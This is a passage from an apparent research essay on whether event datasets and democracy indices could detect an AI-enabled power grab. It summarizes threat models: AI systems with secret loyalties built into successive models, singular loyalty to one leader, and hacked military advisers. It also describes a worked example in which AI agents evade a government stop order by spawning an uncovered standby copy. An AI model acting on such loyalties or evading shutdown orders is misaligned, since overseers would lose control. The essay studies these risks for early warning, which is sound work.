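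If all four datasets were recording the same protests, their counts should rise and fall together. GDELT's correlation with the hand-coded Latin American data was 0.22, where 1 means two series move in step and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for ICEWS was 0.23, and the two automated systems' correlation with each other was only 0.32. GDELT and SPEED both recorded a protest on the same day 17 percent of the time, and ICEWS and SPEED did so 10 percent of the time. Beieler compared daily totals for events of all kinds in ICEWS and Phoenix, another machine-coded dataset, and found a similar correlation of 0.31.

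Agreement improved when Wang and colleagues compared weekly or monthly counts, and when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014. Both results are reassuring for using a monthly model to detect mass unrest, but less so for detecting a handful of unusual events.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the protests had happened. GDELT publishes the web address of the source article for most records, so they collected 431,549 protest records and retrieved the 344,481 articles that were still available. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 records that seemed to describe separate, current protests. Only 49.5 percent of those referred to an actual protest. Overall, 21 percent of the working addresses led to a true protest event, also excluding repeats and protests that were only planned.

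Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, summarized the study as finding that only 21 percent of GDELT's events referred to real protests. That summary is harsher than the study's result, because some of the rejected records were repeat reports of real protests. ICEWS did better. After a keyword filter, about 80 percent of its records were protests, though it also counted some protests more than once.

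One cause was that the software read each sentence without its context, so it often could not tell a new event from a reference to an old one. For example, it might record an article marking the anniversary of an uprising as a new uprising. These figures are for the software of 2013 and 2014 and shouldn't be applied to POLECAT, which codes whole stories.

### Language models as coders

Language models can now take the coding rules as input. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tested four small open models on 1,033 news texts that people had already labeled with PLOVER event types. The two actors in each text were marked, so the models only had to classify what one had done to the other. The score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each type and averages across types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

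| What the models had to distinguish | Given only the names of the types | Given a detailed codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Verbal or material, cooperation or conflict | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 15 PLOVER event types | 0.46 | 0.63 |

With a good codebook, even small models sort events into the four broad classes fairly well. That is enough for many conflict forecasts, but monitoring democratic erosion requires the finer types. On the 15 types, the small general models scored higher than an older dictionary-based program (0.46) but lower than a specialized system built around hand-written rules (0.82).

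The researchers also tested whether the models were following the codebook. For 312 of the texts, they reversed the order of its entries without changing the definitions, and about 21 percent of the answers changed. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 61.9 to 62.5 percent, because new correct answers roughly offset new errors, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Yearly totals of common events might be little affected by this instability, but an event type with three records a year could appear in the data or disappear from it depending on the order of the codebook.

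All four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so larger models may well do better. The researchers did not give human coders the same test.

Rare events are a problem for trained classifiers too. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, trained a general-purpose language model to sort terrorist attacks into nine types and compared it with a model built specially for conflict texts. Both learned from attacks before 2017, and Meher tested them on later ones. Both recognized bombings well, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.96, but struggled with hijackings, sieges and unarmed assaults, which together made up less than 2 percent of cases. Making each hijacking count about 136 times as much as a bombing in training did not fix the problem, with only 613 hijackings to learn from.

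Court packing would supply far fewer training examples. Rarity also makes a trained classifier's flags less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one news event in a thousand is an attack on a court's independence, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everything else. By Bayes' rule, only about 8 percent of the events it flags would be real attacks.

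*GENOME*, a newer dataset by Dell'Orto and Kommandeur, relies entirely on large commercial language models to extract events from an English-language newswire, using PLOVER's 16 types. Dell'Orto and Kommandeur compared its events for February to June 2024 with POLECAT's, but they had no hand-checked events, so the comparison can show where the two datasets differ but not which is right. GENOME's models also return only one core event for nearly every article. If a story reports both Norland's court-packing law and the lawyers' march against it, the models will probably record the march and leave out the law, because the march fits PLOVER's types better.

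GENOME makes checking easier because each record includes a short quotation from the article, which readers can compare with the assigned event type. POLECAT's public users can't make this comparison.

### A growing pool of news

Even if every story were coded perfectly, event counts would show misleading trends when the supply of news changed. Beger and colleagues counted 18.5 million events in ICEWS from 1991 to 2013. Only 2.5 million were from the 1990s and the other 16 million were from 2001 onward, which made the later yearly average nearly five times higher. The increase came from news moving online and a growing collection of stories, not from a fivefold rise in actual events. ICEWS corrected for the growth from 2001 on, but the counts in GDELT kept rising with the number of stories.

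The usual remedy is to divide by the total number of articles. Machine Learning for Peace does this for corruption, measuring it as a share of each month's news in 53 countries. The table uses invented numbers for Norland to show when the method works.

| Month | Articles | Protest records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| The feed adds outlets with a similar mix of stories | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% |
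| The feed adds sports and business sites | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Protests rise tenfold and other political coverage grows with them | 6,000 | 400 | 6.7% |

Dividing event counts by the total removes false growth when new outlets resemble the old ones, but creates a false decline when they differ. In a real crisis, it also makes a tenfold rise look like a threefold one.

According to Wang and colleagues, GDELT added sources over time without fully explaining how, which makes a spike in its counts hard to interpret. El Ouadi and Beskow compared GDELT with the news archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web, for the first half of 2023. The two collections were about the same size but shared only 5.4 percent of their outlets. Common Crawl's news archive included more than 92,000 pages from Nike's website. In GDELT, one Chinese-language site supplied nearly a million articles,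 about 1 percent of the total. If a site like that joined or left the feed, every other share for its country would shift.

Differences between countries are even harder to correct. Beger and colleagues found fewer than 300 ICEWS events per million people in Cameroon and Madagascar for 2001 to 2013, against more than 40,000 in Israel and Lebanon. Most irregular changes of leader happen in countries with little coverage, so a model that compares raw protest counts can miss the connection between protests and a leader's fall. They tried dividing the counts by each country's total without success. They don't say why, but one likely reason is that shares are erratic where news is scarce. In a country with 20 stories a month, one extra story moves the share by several percentage points.

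### Events that reporters miss

An analyst also can't infer much about which places a news pool covers from its size. Hammond and Weidmann (2014), in *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, compared GDELT with two hand-coded conflict datasets. They found a mediocre overall correlation and, at the local level, major geographic bias in how events were reported. They advised researchers who study local conflict to wait for better software before relying on GDELT.

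Comparing datasets that all depend on news can't reveal an event that no journalist reported. That requires records from another source. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) used a military dataset that contained almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan to check which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported. Earlier research had linked phone coverage to more violence, and it seemed to increase violence in the media data too, but it had no effect in the military data.

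Weidmann also proposed a test for researchers who have no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without a phone signal, so if an apparent effect is strong for small attacks and fades for large ones, differences in reporting are probably producing it. The earlier findings on phones and violence in Africa showed this pattern.

The same logic suggests that news coverage would distort the record of coups less than that of other power grabs. Even a small press corps will notice soldiers at the presidential palace, just as it would notice a large attack. A change in who controls a ministry's software is more like a roadside bomb that goes unreported. By analogy, Weidmann's finding about phones suggests a similar problem for research on AI, which could change both how governments behave and how journalists find and write stories. If reports of repression rose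 in countries that had adopted AI, researchers would need a source other than the news to tell whether repression had risen too.

Local newspapers report more events than foreign ones. Machine Learning for Peace compared how national and international outlets covered civic space in 62 countries and concluded that data built only on international coverage fall short. Relying on English-language sources also leaves events out. Wang and colleagues found that the datasets agreed better for countries such as Brazil that appear more often in the Western press. Adding domestic outlets is the obvious way to improve an early-warning system, but it makes the system depend on the outlets that a government can most easily silence.

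### Deliberate silence

Suppose that in a normal month Norland's press publishes 2,000 articles, which yield 40 records of arrests and raids. Critical newspapers account for 500 of the articles and 25 of the records. The government then closes those newspapers and doubles the number of arrests and raids. If the remaining outlets publish as many articles as before and cover the same share of arrests and raids, they produce 1,500 articles and 30 records. The number of records has fallen by a quarter while repression has doubled. Dividing by the number of articles would show no change, because there are still 2 records for every 100 articles.

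Real censorship affects coverage of some events more than others. Researchers at Machine Learning for Peace examined what the press covered in the weeks and months after more than 200 arrests and murders of journalists, using dates from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group. Coverage of several types of event did not change. But after journalists were arrested, the press reported less on police raids, corruption and defamation cases. After journalists were murdered, it reported more on corruption, legal action and raids. Arrests seem to frighten other journalists, while murders may make the surrounding abuses too big a story to avoid, but the coverage data can't establish the reasons.

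A government that prefers arrests to murders would therefore produce the misleading decline. The analysis can't rule out that reports of raids fell partly because there were fewer raids, but it is still direct evidence that pressure on the press can lower the counts an early-warning system depends on.

In Tanzania, the project examined coverage before and after a law that targeted media houses. Critical outlets softened their tone but kept covering the same issues, and international outlets did not make up for the lost criticism. Event records of who arrested whom might be unaffected by the softer tone, but the tone scores that GDELT also supplies would have shifted in the government's favor.

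Pro-government outlets can make bad news less prominent by publishing more favorable stories alongside it. One project classified 9,098 articles from El Salvador's three main newspapers and its most prominent pro-government outlet, covering the month before and the month after a major scandal broke. After the scandal, the pro-government outlet published more favorable stories about President Nayib Bukele and the government. In an event dataset, the extra stories would add records of cooperation and raise the total article count, and both would make the scandal look smaller.

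According to Machine Learning for Peace, governments that are weakening democracy censor more than established democracies do between elections, and they increase censorship in the six months before a vote. Reports would then be least reliable when a warning about a stolen election would be most useful. But the project found this pattern in news data, so some censorship is itself reported, and coverage rarely stops completely at first.

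Exiled journalists can fill some of the gap. GDELT Project's *Mapping The Media* points out that news outlets for persecuted minorities often operate from abroad, frequently in Europe. However, an analyst who sorts outlets by where they are registered would classify these as foreign and might leave them out of a count of domestic news.

Governments also decide what to admit. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg use a formal model to explain why a government would disclose its own illegitimate violence. The possibility that a nongovernmental organization will investigate is central to the model. If they are right, a government that expels investigators may also have less reason to disclose its violence, so reports from both investigators and the government could decline.

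### Machine-written news

AI could also distort event data by adding reports of things that did not happen. None of the tests above looked for AI-written articles, so we have to infer the size of the problem from how the feeds work. GDELT drew on 63,325 web domains in the first half of 2023, far too many for people to vet. An AI-generated story about an invented clash between police and protesters could enter the data as easily as a real newspaper's report.

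Rewritten stories may be a bigger problem than invented ones. AI can turn one report into fifty articles with different wording and different web addresses. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* counted distinct addresses to avoid double counting, but that method would treat these articles as fifty reports of a single event. Fifty articles about a ribbon-cutting would also raise the total number of reports, which would lower every other event's share. Someone planning to seize power could do this on purpose, either to hide real events or to trigger so many false alarms that analysts stop paying attention.

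AI may also reduce the amount of real news available to event datasets. El Ouadi and Beskow note that more news sites are blocking Common Crawl's crawler as news text becomes more valuable for building language models. The sites that block it are probably not a random sample, so an archive could lose established newspapers and keep sites whose text is in less demand.

### What can be corrected

Some of these errors have good remedies. Following a fixed list of outlets removes most of the false growth, and Wang and colleagues credit ICEWS with keeping a fairly consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years. A fixed list also lets an analyst see which outlets stopped publishing or stopped covering the police. Curated lists should keep out most junk sites, though they miss new and small outlets.

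Software can merge repeated stories. GENOME scores each pair of records on how similar their summaries are and whether they share actors, type and place, then merges pairs that score above a threshold. Because it links records in chains, two separate events could become one if a third record resembles both. Dell'Orto and Kommandeur acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold they set.

Software has also become better at locating events, which may ease the geographic problem that worried Hammond and Weidmann. *Geolocating Political Events in Text* (2019) describes a model that was trained on 8,000 labeled sentences and matched human performance at linking events to places, though it can't help with places that no reporter visits.

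Researchers need a reliable standard to test whether a fix works. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2022) describes a framework from the Cline Center that lists 19 types of error that can affect event data. It recommends giving competing systems identical texts and comparing their output with a carefully built set of correct answers. This separates extraction errors from gaps in news coverage. Wang and colleagues' comparison of four datasets could not fully separate the two because each dataset used its own sources.

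Another useful precaution is to withhold a country's reading when coverage falls below a minimum, as GDELT Cloud's *Atlas*, a commercial product, does. This avoids presenting a lack of coverage as calm. A monitor of democratic erosion would also have to investigate the missing readings, since coverage may have fallen because the country lost its press.

Better data do not guarantee better forecasts. Machine Learning for Peace used its domestic news sources to predict sudden changes in nine types of event in 39 countries. It could not make reliable predictions for most combinations of country and event type, but it could predict some changes in some countries with considerable precision.

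All of these corrections improve the counting of listed event types, but none of them helps with events that fit no type on the list. A coder that matched the standard answers perfectly would still have no type for Norland's court-packing law, because those answers use the same 16 types. Adding newspapers would produce more stories about the law but no more records of it. GENOME leaves the type blank when its model cannot assign one, so an analyst could search those records for new kinds of events. But if the model wrongly labels the law SUPPORT, or picks the march as the story's core event, the analyst won't find the law among the blanks.

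## Which steps of an AI-enabled power grab would leave a record?

The court-packing law in Norland involves a vote in parliament that someone could code, but some steps toward an AI-enabled power grab would leave less of a record. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state using AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. We can infer what event data would show by asking, for each step in the paper's scenarios, what a reporter could see and which event code would fit it.

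### Three ways to do without helpers

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse, stall or leave. AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning open obedience to one leader, would end that dependence by replacing them. In one scenario, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and insists that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. In another, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Neither leader has to be planning a coup. Leaders want obedient systems for everyday reasons, and it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when the president and the courts disagree about the law.

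Davidson and colleagues think a secret loyalty, one the AI system's users don't know about, would most likely come from the head of a leading AI company. The head could have the company's internal AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until a ministry or an army was using a system that had it. In April 2025 they judged that doing this to a prominent system unnoticed would be very hard, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception developers could train into AI was easy to discover. They expected it to become much easier once AI systems did the development work, since few people would then be in a position to notice.

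Exclusive access to the most capable systems could grow out of current practice. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required them to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. An executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity gains, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. Either could then use AI for legal, strategic and hacking work that would otherwise take a large staff, any of whom might object or talk.

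These mechanisms can also enable one another. For example, if a company's internal systems openly obey its chief executive, the executive can order them to build hidden loyalties into the systems that the company sells.

### What refusals add to the record

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey, and the Justice Department's third-ranking official carried out the order. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode as an example of officials refusing instructions they consider unethical. A coder using PLOVER would record two resignations and a dismissal. If software had carried out the dismissal on the president's instruction, the coder would have recorded only the dismissal, and the public would have had less reason to think that something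 was wrong.

Much of what monitors count comes from people who refuse to join a plot or who report it. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and some of them warn the government. Plotters have to recruit helpers, and each person they approach might go to the police or a newspaper. The Cline Center can include failed conspiracies in its coup data only because somebody exposed them or claimed to have done so. A plotter who gave the same tasks to obedient AI systems would approach fewer people, so the plot would have fewer chances of being exposed.

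Some ordinary coups have also needed very few people, so they gave reporters little to notice in advance. According to Davidson and colleagues, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. AI could make a plot just as hard to notice in a country with a large army and a professional civil service, where it would otherwise need many more people.

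The three mechanisms mostly remove events that insiders cause. Opposition parties, judges, journalists and crowds would still react to whatever they discovered. Hidden steps can also enter the record late, once someone discovers them. For example, the codebook of the Democratic Erosion Consortium lists Hungary's use of spyware against more than 200 people, which had been discovered, as an example of increased surveillance. A secret loyalty would also have to be discovered before anyone could code it, and by then the people who built it in might already control the police.

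### Routes without a plot

Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible scenarios, the person at the center of a power grab initially wants much less power than they would gain from a takeover. They also describe changes that would make a takeover easier regardless of anyone's intent. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, a government could enforce every tax rule and permit requirement against its critics without passing a new law. Event data might show more arrests and fines but not their cause, because the law had not changed.

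Another such change is a shift in government revenue from taxes on citizens to taxes on AI companies. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and relying on taxes from AI companies could have the same effect. The shift would show up in budget figures over many years, not as an event on a particular date. Davidson and colleagues also mention, without judging how plausible it is, that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of a country's resources. It might never break a law, and POLECAT's software would delete stories about its growth before coding because they are financial news.

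In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe a process with no power-seeker. They argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, the need weakens through many separate decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them. This prediction about incentives would be hard to test with event data because it involves no conspirators and no particular act to look for.

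*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyzes a more technical failure that can also happen without anyone plotting it. In compute-sovereignty capture, a civilian authority can no longer control important computing in some essential way, such as by stopping a dangerous AI program, and has no independent way to restore that control. The authority keeps its legal powers and may still own the machines.

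They worked through one imagined defense system by hand. It has five AI agents, each with a narrow job, and the government has just ordered a dangerous program to stop. No agent can defeat the order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents can. For instance, the agent that schedules computing jobs labels the program critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order does not cover the copy, because the copy did not exist when the government issued the order. Another agent, which keeps critical services running, then starts the copy.

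In this example, the agents get the necessary permissions from a package of four emergency measures. Each has a sensible purpose and its own approving office, and no single measure is enough, so a reporter who learned of only one would see a dull administrative change. The official order record also still shows that the stop is in force while the program runs, so if a journalist asked, the government would give a wrong answer in good faith. Sahoo and Shenk ran no experiment and say that their analysis does not show that capture has happened anywhere. Their example shows only that such a failure is possible in a system of that design.

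### The steps and their codes

The table below lists steps from Davidson and colleagues' illustrative scenarios, set in AI companies, armies and governments, and the nearest code for each step in PLOVER and in the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset. The codes are judgments based on the two codebooks, and another coder might choose differently in some rows.

| Step | Public trace | Nearest PLOVER type | Nearest category in the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset | Would it be recorded? |
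|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company or project** | | | | |
| Managers approve a system that will follow unethical orders if they are legal | None, unless an engineer leaks the dispute | None | None | Not at all |
| The project's head replaces researchers with AI systems that answer to one person | Layoffs, perhaps in the business press | None | None | Not at all |
| Those systems hide a loyalty in all later systems | None | None | None | Not at all |
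| The government tries to break up a dominant AI company | Lawsuits and official statements | ACCUSE | Perhaps State Attempts at Democratization or to Prevent Backsliding | Misleadingly, as a routine business case |
| The company's head takes the capital with drones | Violence and a declaration of power | ASSAULT, MOBILIZE | Coup or Regime Collapse | Clearly |
| **Military** | | | | |
| The army buys robots that may put the head of state above the law | Contract notices, budget debates | COOPERATE or MOBILIZE | None | Misleadingly, as a routine purchase |
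| A few officials keep the strongest hacking tools to themselves | None | None | None | Not at all |
| Plotters hack the army's AI adviser so that it tells officers a coup has already succeeded | None until later | None | None | Not at all |
| The plotters seize government buildings | Troops in the capital | MOBILIZE, COERCE | Coup or Regime Collapse | Clearly |
| **Government** | | | | |
| The president deploys AI that puts presidential directives first | A decree, press criticism | None for the decree, ACCUSE for its critics | Weakened Civil Service or Integrity Institutions | Clearly in the erosion dataset, but not in PLOVER |
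| Officials resign in protest | Resignation letters | RETREAT | Check on Central Power by Civil Service | Misleadingly in PLOVER, clearly in the erosion dataset |
| Judges allow the automation under pressure | A ruling | SUPPORT or none | None for a single ruling | Misleadingly, as cooperation, or not at all |
| The government prosecutes opponents selectively | Arrests and trials | COERCE, SANCTION | Repression of the Opposition | Clearly |
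| The government stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power | Power cuts, official accusations | ACCUSE | External Influence or Invasion | Misleadingly, with the wrong culprit |
| The leader invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature | Decrees | COERCE | Suspension of Laws or the Constitution | Clearly |

Nearly all the steps that both schemes would record clearly are things rulers and officers did long before AI existed. The steps specific to AI mostly fall in the other rows, partly because the codebooks' designers worked from past cases. But adding a code for "hides a loyalty in a model" would not help, because nobody outside the company would have a report to code.

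Misleading records could do more harm than missing ones. PLOVER codes a resignation as yielding, which it treats as a form of cooperation. If twenty officials resign in protest against an illegal order, the country will look calmer to an analyst who counts cooperative events. Analysts can fix this by treating resignations separately, but only if they notice the problem.

A staged cyberattack would produce a worse error. If a government attacked its own power grid and blamed a neighbor, the event data would show a foreign threat, and many forecasting models would raise their estimate of international conflict. The records would accurately report what officials said, but they would be wrong about who carried out the attack unless investigators identified the real attacker.

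The decree that puts presidential directives first is the most useful test of the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, because it is public and new. The Democratic Erosion Consortium tells coders to record a precursor when a leader intimidates officials or replaces some of them with allies, and a symptom when a leader restructures agencies to bring them under direct control. An AI system that takes over an official's job could fit either description. If ministries replaced their staff with AI one office at a time, coders might reasonably record a series of precursors and never record the symptom they add up to. In a country whose president already commands the executive branch, a coder might record nothing.

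Actions by companies are also hard to code. Coders can name domestic and multinational corporations and social media platforms as actors, but the dataset's categories concern checks between government bodies or between government and citizens. A company that became able to override the government would fit no obvious category until it attempted a coup.

PLOVER's software recognizes conventional steps better than technological ones. When Halterman and colleagues tested their classifiers, the martial law classifier caught every case in a set of 21 stories, although about 18 percent of the stories it flagged were wrong. The resignation classifier did even better. The classifier for the "technology" context missed about a quarter of the technology stories in a set of 75, and about a quarter of those it flagged were about something else. The test sets were small, and they came from the same pool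 of articles as the training data, so real-world performance is probably worse. An analyst who searched POLECAT for technology stories to find AI-related steps would have to rely on this classifier.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Two developments in 2026 show how these codes work when nobody has established that a power grab is under way. One is a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a February 26 statement to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to use AI for illegal surveillance and that a private company should not decide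 how the military operates.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

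PLOVER would capture this sequence well, because two parties acted against each other in public. The department's demand is a REQUEST, and the company's refusal is a REJECT. The order to stop using the products fits SANCTION, and the lawsuit is probably an ACCUSE. Software could add the contexts "military", "legal" and "technology". The records would accurately describe an escalating dispute between a government and a supplier, but they would omit its subject, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because PLOVER has no field for contract terms.

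The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset has no category for a dispute with a supplier. A coder who accepted Anthropic's argument that the government had punished it for its views might consider Curtailed Civil Liberties, but that category is for restrictions on citizens at large. Increased Surveillance would be wrong, because the dispute was over what a contract should allow and nobody had shown that such surveillance was taking place. The California ruling fits Check on Executive by Judiciary, but no category fits the appeals court's decision. If coders recorded only the California ruling, the dataset would show that one court restrained the president but not that another declined to.

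How the dispute affects the risk of a power grab is debatable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts, relying on such terms being hard for a government to remove on its own. By that reasoning, pressure on a supplier to drop its limits weakens a safeguard. They also recommend more government oversight of AI companies, because company leaders are among the people most able to seize power, which suggests that an elected government has good reason not to let a supplier restrict lawful military operations. Event data can't settle which interpretation is right, and an impartial coder should record what each side did without adopting either.

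The dispute left so many records because the company refused. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included limits on surveillance and weapons. Such an agreement would probably produce one AGREE or COOPERATE record, whatever limits it contained. If every supplier had quietly accepted the department's terms, the data would show only a few routine contracts.

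### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The other development is the Pentagon's plan to bring its drone efforts together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December 2026, the military technology news outlet DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo, dated November 30, that includes a target for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027.

The planned command is hard to code because the government is acting on itself. A coder who insisted on a PLOVER type might choose MOBILIZE, which would suggest a military alert, while a stricter coder would record nothing. In the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, the closest candidate is Creation of Parallel Structures, which the Democratic Erosion Consortium illustrates with the security bodies that President Erdoğan set up outside parliamentary and judicial oversight after Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. But the planned command would be part of the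 existing military, and nothing in the reported plan suggests it is meant to escape oversight. Militarization of Civilian Governance does not fit either, because drone warfare is already a military task, so the plan should not be entered.

Armed forces reorganize often, so a system that treated each new command as a warning would raise many false alarms. The risk of a power grab depends on who could give orders to large numbers of autonomous weapons, whether several officials would have to approve those orders, and how the weapons would respond to an unlawful one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A newspaper report on the opening of a command could read the same whether or not the command followed that rule, unless the reporter had obtained the command procedures.

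### Databases of AI incidents

The two best-known databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news reports of harm or near harm involving AI, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They are more focused on AI than lists of protests and coups are, but both depend on news, so they can't include a step in a power grab that no reporter has found.

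These databases also organize their records around harm. The OECD monitor's entry *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks*, from May 2026, covers articles about how a few large technology companies control most of the computing power that AI needs. The monitor classifies it as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, and according to the entry no specific incident or harm had yet occurred. That classification is reasonable, but it suggests that most early steps of a power grab would also be recorded as hazards. A company that trains a system to obey one executive hasn't hurt anyone yet, so even if a reporter found out, the story would probably go into the database as a hazard.

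Still, unlike PLOVER, the hazard label can apply to a condition as well as an act. PLOVER can't record that four or five companies own most of the world's AI chips, because that isn't something one actor did to another on a particular day. An analyst who wanted to track concentration could start from the monitor's list of hazards.

But this entry would be of little use to the analyst. It names no company or country, and it lists the industry as IT infrastructure, the affected parties as business and the general public, and both the business function and the AI task as "other". An AI system wrote both the summary and the explanation of the label, and according to a disclaimer on the page, the monitor's information does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry is based on commentary, so a rise in the number of such hazards recorded could mean that control over computing is becoming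 more concentrated, or only that more people are writing about it. An early-warning system that used these counts would therefore be affected by changes in news coverage, as systems that use protest counts are.

### Public acts that are hard to avoid

A skeptic can reply that nobody can take over a state in private. In all of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios that end in a coup, the final act would be front-page news. Robots surround the White House, small drones patrol the capital, officers take government buildings, or a leader dissolves the legislature. A ruler needs people to know who is in charge, so some announcement is almost unavoidable. Both coding schemes have codes for these acts, and POLECAT would probably record them within days.

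Many of the earlier steps would also be hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them require the armed forces to have already put autonomous weapons into wide use. In a democracy, that takes several years of budgets, contracts, factory production, exercises and political arguments. They concede that building a significant military force is slow and visible today, which is why nobody can raise a private army in secret. The fourth way, a rapid and secret build-up, depends on AI that can design weapons and run factories with almost no human workers.

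The skeptic's other argument is that the AI these scenarios need may not exist for a long time. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI was then too limited to help much with a coup, and that all three mechanisms depended on much more advanced systems. They noted that opinions varied widely on when such systems would arrive. Some heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within about five years, while the median forecasts in a 2023 survey of researchers ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined it. Until then, a plotter would still need engineers, officers and officials, who could refuse, leak or resign.

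This half of the case has since weakened. AI systems have become much better at software work and hacking, the skills that exclusive access and secret loyalty depend on. But no country has replaced its soldiers or its civil service with machines, so singular loyalty on the scale the scenarios describe remains hypothetical. An assessment from early 2025 is a poor guide to what a company's internal models can do now, and outsiders can't easily check.

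The argument about public acts is convincing for the final steps but less so for the earlier ones, which could be visible without being recognizable as part of a power grab. The public would see the army buy robots, but the part of the robots' specification that puts the president above the courts could stay confidential. Treating every large purchase of military AI as a warning would miss few of the coups that need autonomous weapons, but almost all of the alarms would be false.

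## Would a warning arrive in time, and would anyone act on it?

A correct warning helps only if it arrives before the seizure of power and someone who receives it acts. Among the sources forecasters use, V-Dem publishes its scores once a year, while GDELT adds records every 15 minutes. Some attempts to seize power are over before they appear in most of these sources. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, sent troops into parliament and backed down within about six hours.

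### How long the records take

V-Dem's report comes out every March, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Reports* page, and covers the previous calendar year. If Norland's president took control of the courts in January 2025, the change would first appear in a published score about fourteen months later. If the takeover happened in December 2025, the wait would be about three months.

V-Dem can take much longer to classify a country as moving away from democracy. Under the default thresholds in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), an episode of decline starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year on the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, but it counts only once the total fall reaches 0.10. Suppose Norland's score drops by 0.02 every year from 2020. The total fall reaches 0.10 at the end of 2024, and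 V-Dem reports the episode in March 2025, more than five years after the decline began.

Nord and colleagues say the high thresholds are meant to avoid false positives caused by noise in the data, and they accept that the count for recent years may rise later, as it did for 2021. Once a country qualifies, V-Dem back-dates the start of its episode. The finished dataset would therefore show Norland's decline starting in 2020, although the versions published from 2021 to 2024 showed no episode. Testing a forecasting model on the finished dataset therefore uses information that nobody had at the time.

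Other definitions also require a wait. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count a country as backsliding only after at least five years of continuous decline. To separate gradual erosion from sudden breaks, they also exclude countries whose liberal democracy score falls by more than 0.084 points in a year, the average fall after a coup. The US score fell by 0.18 in 2025, so the US would not meet their definition.

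Sudden falls reach V-Dem's threshold within a single year, but they are the falls people least need an index to notice. Nord and colleagues count only six countries with larger one-year falls since 2000. Five were military coups and the sixth was a self-coup in Tunisia, and all six were in the news long before V-Dem scored them.

### The limit on fast detection

Event data arrive sooner, but an analyst still needs enough events to tell a real change from chance. Suppose news from Norland normally yields two records a month of officials threatening or punishing judges. A month with four is weak evidence of a change, because chance would produce four or more in about one month in seven. The analyst has to wait for more evidence, and the wait is longer if false alarms have to be rare.

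Statisticians worked out the limit in the early 1970s. The shortest achievable average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(*T*) / *D*

Here *T* is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and ln is the natural logarithm. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly one observation, on average, favors the new situation over the old one. For a monthly count that rises from an average of *a* to an average of *b*,

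*D* = *b* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*)

For a rise from 2 to 3, *D* is 3 × ln(1.5) − 1, or 0.216. If we allow one false alarm per country per decade, *T* is 120 months, its logarithm is 4.79, and the delay is about 22 months. If we allow one false alarm a year across 170 countries, or one per country every 170 years, *T* is 2,040 months and the delay is about 35 months.

| Rise in the monthly count | *D* | Delay with one false alarm per country per decade | Delay with one false alarm a year across 170 countries |
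|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.216 | 22 months (11) | 35 months (23) |
| 2 to 4 | 0.773 | 6 months (4) | 10 months (8) |
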